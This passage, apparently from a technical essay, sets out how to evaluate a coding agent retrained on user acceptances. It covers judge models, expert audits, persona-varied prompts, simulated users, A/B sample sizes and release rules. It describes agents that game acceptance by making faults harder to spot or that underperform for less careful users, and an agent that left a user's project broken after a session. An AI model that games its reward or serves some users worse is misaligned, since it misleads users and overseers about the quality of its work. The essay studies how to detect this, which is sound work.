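The researchers then picked out the cases where the answer written with feedback fixed the error and the answer written without it did not. They asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answer was better. It tended to favour changes of style, and chose the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time on the planted errors and 34% of the time in real conversations. Models were also worse at judging errors they couldn't fix without help. In a related test, the larger model picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error itself, and 72.2% when it needed the feedback.

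The evidence from planted errors is stronger than the evidence from real conversations. In both, a language model judged whether an error had been fixed, and its judgments matched a human check well on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they trained no models on the feedback. Liu and colleagues tested training and got mixed results, though with GPT-4 as the judge.

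The two papers therefore partly address different questions. A complaint can help fix the answer it refers to, even if training on thousands of complaints doesn't improve a model on harder problems. Who complains probably matters too. Liu and colleagues used chats from the general public, whereas the Qwen Team had better results with senior engineers' reactions. Many complaints are also matters of taste. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints, it classified only 47.9% as ones that would apply to every user who asked the same question.

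The judge did worst on errors the model couldn't fix by itself, where users know something the model doesn't. This is the most worrying result for a developer, who could discard the most informative complaints by letting a language model decide which ones are valid. Filtering with a judge model also left gaps in the experiment with simulated users.

A safer use is to replace users' acceptances with the model's verdicts in prediction-powered inference and keep the expert audit. The method still works if the model judges poorly, and a good judge reduces the number of audits needed. If a model wrongly passed only 15% of B's changes and made no other mistakes, the standard error with 500 audits would fall from 2.1 points to about 1.6.

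### When the experts are wrong

Experts disagree about whether code is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an experiment by Le and colleagues in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches. Five developers assessed each patch independently, and all five agreed on only 118 patches (62.4%). If their mistakes were independent, each developer would have been wrong about 9% of the time (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62), and a majority vote of three would be wrong only about 2% of the time. But real mistakes probably cluster on the hardest patches, where voting helps less. The developers also hadn't maintained the projects, so they may not have known what the code was supposed to do. Automatically generated tests later exposed faults in patches that earlier reviewers had labelled correct.

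Experts agree more when they have a specific list of faults to look for. The two people who checked every program for Mousavi and colleagues agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.97) because they were looking for known security errors. But a list won't include the kinds of fault that the agent has only just started to make.

Automatic checkers can also become less reliable when used on different code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes how Yang and colleagues tested nine checkers on 1,988 new patches that looked plausible, of which 83 were correct. Checkers that compared patches for similarity or had learned from earlier examples did worse on the new patches, and those that ran the code wrongly rejected some complex changes. A team that has validated a checker on small edits would need to validate it again before using it on an agent's changes across many files.

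If training makes faults harder for everyone to see, a larger audit will give a more precise estimate but won't remove the bias from missed faults. Suppose the auditors in the invented example miss 10% of A's faulty changes but 28% of B's, an 18-point rise close to the one Wen and colleagues measured on programming tasks. The audit would put A's sound share at 64% and B's at about 57%, a gap of 7 points instead of 20. To help auditors catch more faults, the team can give them more time, the full test suite and the user's original request. It can also plant faults in the audit to measure how many the auditors miss.

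## Checking the retrained agent group by group

After reweighting the data and correcting for missed faults, a developer still has to find out whether the retrained agent is better, and for which users. Tests with experts and simulated users can catch a bad version before it affects anyone's project. A trial with real users catches problems those tests miss, though some problems appear only after months of use.

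### Blind comparison by experts

The team has both the old and the retrained agent carry out a few hundred real requests drawn from every group of users. Experts then see each pair of results in random order, without labels, and judge which is better, if either.

In the invented example, suppose version A is the old agent and B the new one. 60% of A's changes and 40% of B's are sound, and their faults are unrelated. Only A's change is sound in 36% of pairs (60% × 60%), and only B's is sound in 16% (40% × 40%). The experts see no difference in the rest. They prefer A in 69% of the decided pairs, meaning those where they see a difference, and 100 pairs give about an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the experts miss 10% of A's faults and 28% of B's, they prefer A in only 57% of the decided pairs, and the team needs about 720 pairs for the same chance. The warning sign at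 this stage is that users accept more from the new version while experts prefer the old one.

Experts shouldn't know which version they are judging, because people's expectations of a model can be wrong. Kim, Wu and Kim (*SWE-WhatIf*, 2026) asked 16 users of coding agents to predict how three agents would rank on one of the users' own sessions, then to rank them from simulated replays with the names hidden. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. On average, they placed the smaller models higher than they had predicted. This shows that a model's reputation is a poor substitute for looking at its work, but it doesn't prove that names bias judgement, since the participants had also seen new evidence.

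The team should decide in advance which result would stop the release. OpenAI's expert testers said the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway because its other measures looked good.

### The same task with different cues about the user

An agent that has learned to do careful work only for careful people can pass an expert comparison if the test requests sound like careful people wrote them. To catch this, the team gives the agent the same task several times, changing only the clues about who is asking.

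Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, ran a test of this kind on two models that had not been through a suspect round of training. They gave each model 1,055 programming problems, once with no description of the user and once with each of 18 descriptions, which combined three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience. The descriptions were irrelevant to the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average solve rate was 1.54 percentage points lower when the prompt described the user, and the largest drop for any description was 3.6%. GPT-OSS-120B did better with every description, by 3.4–5.7%.

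The researchers tried five ways of presenting the user and kept the one that made the models refer to the description most, so the results probably overstate the effect a passing clue would have. They also left out the answers GPT-OSS-120B didn't finish, which numbered 275 with no description and between 177 and 228 with each description, so the scores don't all cover the same problems.

These results show that irrelevant facts about the user can shift a model's scores by a few points in either direction, so a small gap in the new agent is not evidence that training caused it. The team has to run the test on the old version too and check whether the gap has widened. For example, if the old agent's changes are sound 60% of the time whoever seems to be asking, and the new agent's are sound 60% of the time for a user who mentions tests but 45% for one who writes "just make it work", the new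 agent fails the check because a 15-point gap has opened between the two users.

The average can also hide opposite changes on different tasks. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) put short user biographies in front of multiple-choice questions and measured how often a model answered a question correctly for some users but not for others. A team can likewise list and read the tasks that its agent solves only for users who seem careful.

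The clues that matter are those that distinguish careful reviewers from quick ones in the agent's real traffic, and nationality and gender are probably not among them. A team can find these clues by training a simple classifier to guess a user's group from the opening of a session. If the classifier succeeds, the agent could learn the same distinction. A team that tests many clues also needs to correct for multiple comparisons. Gupta and colleagues, who made 18 comparisons, required a significance level of 0.05 ÷ 18, or about 0.003.

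### Simulated users of several kinds

Fixed prompts test only the start of a session, whereas a simulated user can reply, object and decide when the work is finished. In *SWE-JOURNEY*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built four such users and had each direct 13 models through the same 30 long programming tasks. They sorted the people in *SWE-chat* into four levels of expertise and gave each simulated user the habits that were unusually common at one level. Whenever the simulated user considered a stage of the work finished, the researchers ran hidden tests on it, and they ran all the tests again when the session ended.

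| Simulated user | Turns per session | Tests passed when the user thought a stage was finished | Tests passed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | 13.6 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Product manager | 7.8 | 26.5% | 30.5% |
| New developer | 25.8 | 28.6% | 35.6% |
| Software architect | 25.9 | 78.1% | 78.5% |

The non-coder considered work finished when about four in five of the tests for the requested features still failed. A reward based on acceptance would have counted these stages as successes.

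The models did better with the architect than with the non-coder on identical tasks. This doesn't show that they worked less hard for the non-coder, because the architect both states requirements clearly and checks the results. When the researchers gave the models every requirement at the start, with no conversation, the models did worse than with the architect but better than with the other three simulated users. For a release decision, the useful comparison is between the old and new versions with the same simulated user. If the architect's score rises and the non-coder's falls, the update has helped one group at the other's expense.

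A benchmark with a single type of user can't show how a retrained agent performs for other types. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) simulates only the expert nitpicker, the most common type of user in *SWE-chat*, who writes short messages, cares about exact details and adds requirements gradually. The best models solved about half of the 75 tasks when they received full instructions and about a quarter when this user directed them. Replacing the nitpicker with a neutral user who gave out the requirements when asked raised four of the five models' scores by 2.7 to 6.7 points. An agent tuned to do well on this benchmark could therefore still be worse for beginners.

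*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has more variety but is harder to interpret, because it pairs each of its 100 tasks with a single user, such as a student who needs explanations or a shop owner who can't install software. It scores the code and the user's special requirements separately. With GPT-6 Luna as the agent, no task for designers passed on both. The agent met the designers' special requirements in four of the five graded cases, but the code itself failed all nine valid checks. That may be because the designers had the hardest tasks. To compare groups, a team should give every task to every simulated user, as Deng and colleagues did.

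Separate scores can still reveal faults that a satisfied user would miss. In one session, the agent gave a shop owner a fix and a script to reverse it, and the conversation ended with favourable judgements. But the agent had tested the script, which removed the fix, and left the project that way.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

Kim and colleagues compared simulators by giving them recorded coding sessions and asking for the user's next message. On similarity to the real message, scored from 0 to 100, their own simulator got 53 and one in the style of *SWE-INTERACT* got 35. The 16 participants, who were real users, marked 49% of the messages simulating them as sounding like them, 38% as partly so and 13% as not like them.

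Looser comparisons give higher figures. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) checked whether simulated follow-up messages contained the same requirements as the real ones. Of 171 pairs, 60% matched exactly, 30% matched in part and 11% did not match. *SWE-Together* (2026) scored, from 0 to 1, how closely its simulator kept to the original user's requests. It grouped sessions by coding model, and six of the seven groups scored between 0.70 and 0.72. The simulator therefore kept to the requests about equally well with most models, which matters more for comparing two versions of an agent than the exact score.

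Simulated users make some consistent errors that favour the agent. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. On a combined index of behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate batches of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators gave complete information early and, when the agent made a mistake, changed course instead of complaining. This excessive cooperation raised the agent's success rate above its rate with real people. The simulators also rated the service more favourably than real people did.

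Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the user. Their simulated users matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. A team should therefore keep the simulator fixed when it compares two versions of an agent, and repeat the comparison with a second simulating model. A predicted change of 5 points in one group's success rate is too small to trust by itself.

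These benchmarks lack the user who matters most here, a skilled programmer who accepts the agent's work without reading it. Kim and colleagues' simulated user reads every command the agent runs and its result, though they note that a real user may only skim. Deng and colleagues defined their users by expertise rather than by how closely they read. A team could simulate the missing user by showing the simulator only the agent's closing message, then running hidden tests on whatever it accepts. No published study seems to have done this with a coding agent, so the results would need checking against real users who review quickly.

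### Testing on real users

Next, the team gives the new version to some real users and compares them with people who keep the old one. It should assign each user to one version rather than assigning each session separately. Someone who used both versions might distrust the good one after a fault in the other, and if that person left, the team could not tell which version was the cause.

The team also has to group people using data from before the test. If it groups them by their behavior during the test, a careful reviewer who stops checking because the new version looks polished will move into the quick group, and the careful group will appear unharmed. Where contracts allow, the test should include business accounts, whose reactions are missing from the training data.

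The usual rule for the number of decisions needed from each version is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

where p is the acceptance rate and δ is the smallest change worth detecting. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size δ. To detect a fall from 60% to 55% among careful reviewers, the team needs 16 × 0.24 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,540 decisions per version.

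This assumes that every decision is independent, but one person's decisions resemble each other. The team therefore has to multiply the number of decisions by the correction used earlier for weighted data, 1 + (m − 1) × r. Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2019) give an equivalent formula for the variance of one user's average in *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing*. If each careful reviewer makes 10 decisions and r is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and the team needs about 2,920 decisions per version, from about 290 users.

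*All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) shows the effects of ignoring this correlation. The usual formula predicted that one test at Apple would take a week with 10% of the traffic, but the test needed four weeks. In a simulation, a test that was too small because it left out the correlation reported a nonexistent difference in 11.4% of runs instead of 5%.

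The invented example has 600 careful reviewers, so half of them, 300, are just enough for a one-week test to detect a 5-point fall. Running the test longer helps less than one might expect, because it only adds decisions by the same people.

| Fall from 60% to detect | Careful reviewers needed per version, one week | Four weeks | However long the test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 290 | 190 | 150 |
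| 2 points | 1,820 | 1,180 | 960 |

With 300 people per version, the team cannot reliably detect a 2-point fall by this method. It could do somewhat better by adjusting for each person's acceptance rate from before the test, but in a small group some losses will always be too small to detect.

### A release rule and what it costs

A simple rule would be to release the new version unless some named group shows a statistically significant loss. This would stop version B, whose acceptance rate is 4 points higher than A's overall but 20 points lower among careful reviewers, but the easiest way to pass is to run a small test. With 30 careful reviewers per version, the team would detect a real 5-point fall only about 15% of the time.

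The opposite rule requires evidence that no group has lost more than an agreed margin, such as 5 points. An update then fails if the test is too small to rule out a larger loss. With 290 careful reviewers per version, an update that changes nothing for them has an 80% chance of passing.

As the number of groups grows, either rule blocks more harmless updates unless the team tests more users. Under the simple rule, a harmless update has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant loss in each group by luck, so with ten independent groups it has a 22% chance of being blocked. Dividing the significance level by ten fixes that, but raises the number of users needed from 290 to about 490 per group for each version. Under the stricter rule, a harmless update that passes in each group 80% of the time would pass in all ten only 11% of the time. Raising this to 90% would take about 665 users per group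 for each version. Before it sees any results, a team should therefore name a few groups that it has reason to worry about.

Giving every group a veto is also debatable. Almost any improvement makes somebody worse off, and a group of 50 people with unusual habits could block a change that helps thousands. The veto is easiest to defend for correctness, where a fall in one group's share of sound changes means its members are getting more broken code. For matters of taste, such as how much the agent explains, the team might reasonably accept a small loss in one group for a large gain in another. The rule therefore has to specify the measure as well as the margin. For correctness, the measure should be the experts' audit, not how often users accept the changes.

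The rule also slows releases. Cursor's five-hour cycle could produce more than 30 versions a week, and no team can run a one-week test on each. A team could instead run the automatic checks on every version, keep a random sample of users from each group on a frozen older version, and compare them with everyone else once a week. This would also catch a slow decline. If each of 30 updates lowered acceptance among careful reviewers by 0.1 points, no test of a single update would detect the change, but acceptance would fall 3 points in a week. However, users on the frozen version would wait longer for improvements.

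### Watching the mix of users after release

Once everyone has the new version, an average can change because the mix of users has changed. Suppose the developer releases version B and half of the careful reviewers stop using it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quick reviewers' acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Careful reviewers' acceptance rate | 40% | 40% |
| Pooled acceptance | 72% | 75.6% |
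| User-weighted acceptance | 56% | 62.9% |
| Pooled acceptance, using the original mix of decisions | 72% | 72% |

Neither group has changed its behaviour, yet both averages rise. To separate the effect of the mix from a real change in acceptance, the team can split any change in pooled acceptance into two parts:

change = Σ (new share − old share) × old rate + Σ new share × (new rate − old rate)

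Each sum runs over the groups, and a share is the fraction of decisions that belong to a group. The first part is the effect of the mix of groups. Here it is 8.9% × 80 − 8.9% × 40, or 3.6 points, which is the entire rise. Holding the shares fixed, as in the last row of the table, removes the rise.

The mix of users can also make a good version look bad. In an example from Nie and colleagues, acceptance-style rates rise from 67% to 83% in one group and from 33% to 50% in the other. The pooled rate still falls from 64% to 54%, because most observations of the new version come from the group with lower rates. Nie and colleagues recommend analysing each group separately and continually comparing its numbers of users and observations between versions. A fall in either number among careful reviewers on the new version is an early sign that they are using it less.

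Changes in the departure rate take longer to detect because each person can leave only once, which gives the team one observation per user. To detect a rise in monthly departures from 5% to 8%, the team needs about 1,080 people per version. With the 300 careful reviewers in each half of the invented example, it could detect only a rise to about 11% or more. A small developer would do better to interview the people who leave than to wait for a statistically significant result.

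The team should also plot each group's acceptance rate next to the share of accepted changes that users later undo, repair or complain about. After a good update, acceptance rises and that share falls or stays level. If both rise, the agent has probably become better at getting reviewers to accept flawed changes. Moving from A to B in the invented example would show this pattern, since pooled acceptance and complaints both rise.

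This warning fails if the new version's faults are also harder to find later, as in the earlier case where users undid as many changes from A as from B. The team therefore has to continue the expert audit, including the planted faults, after release on a random sample from every group.
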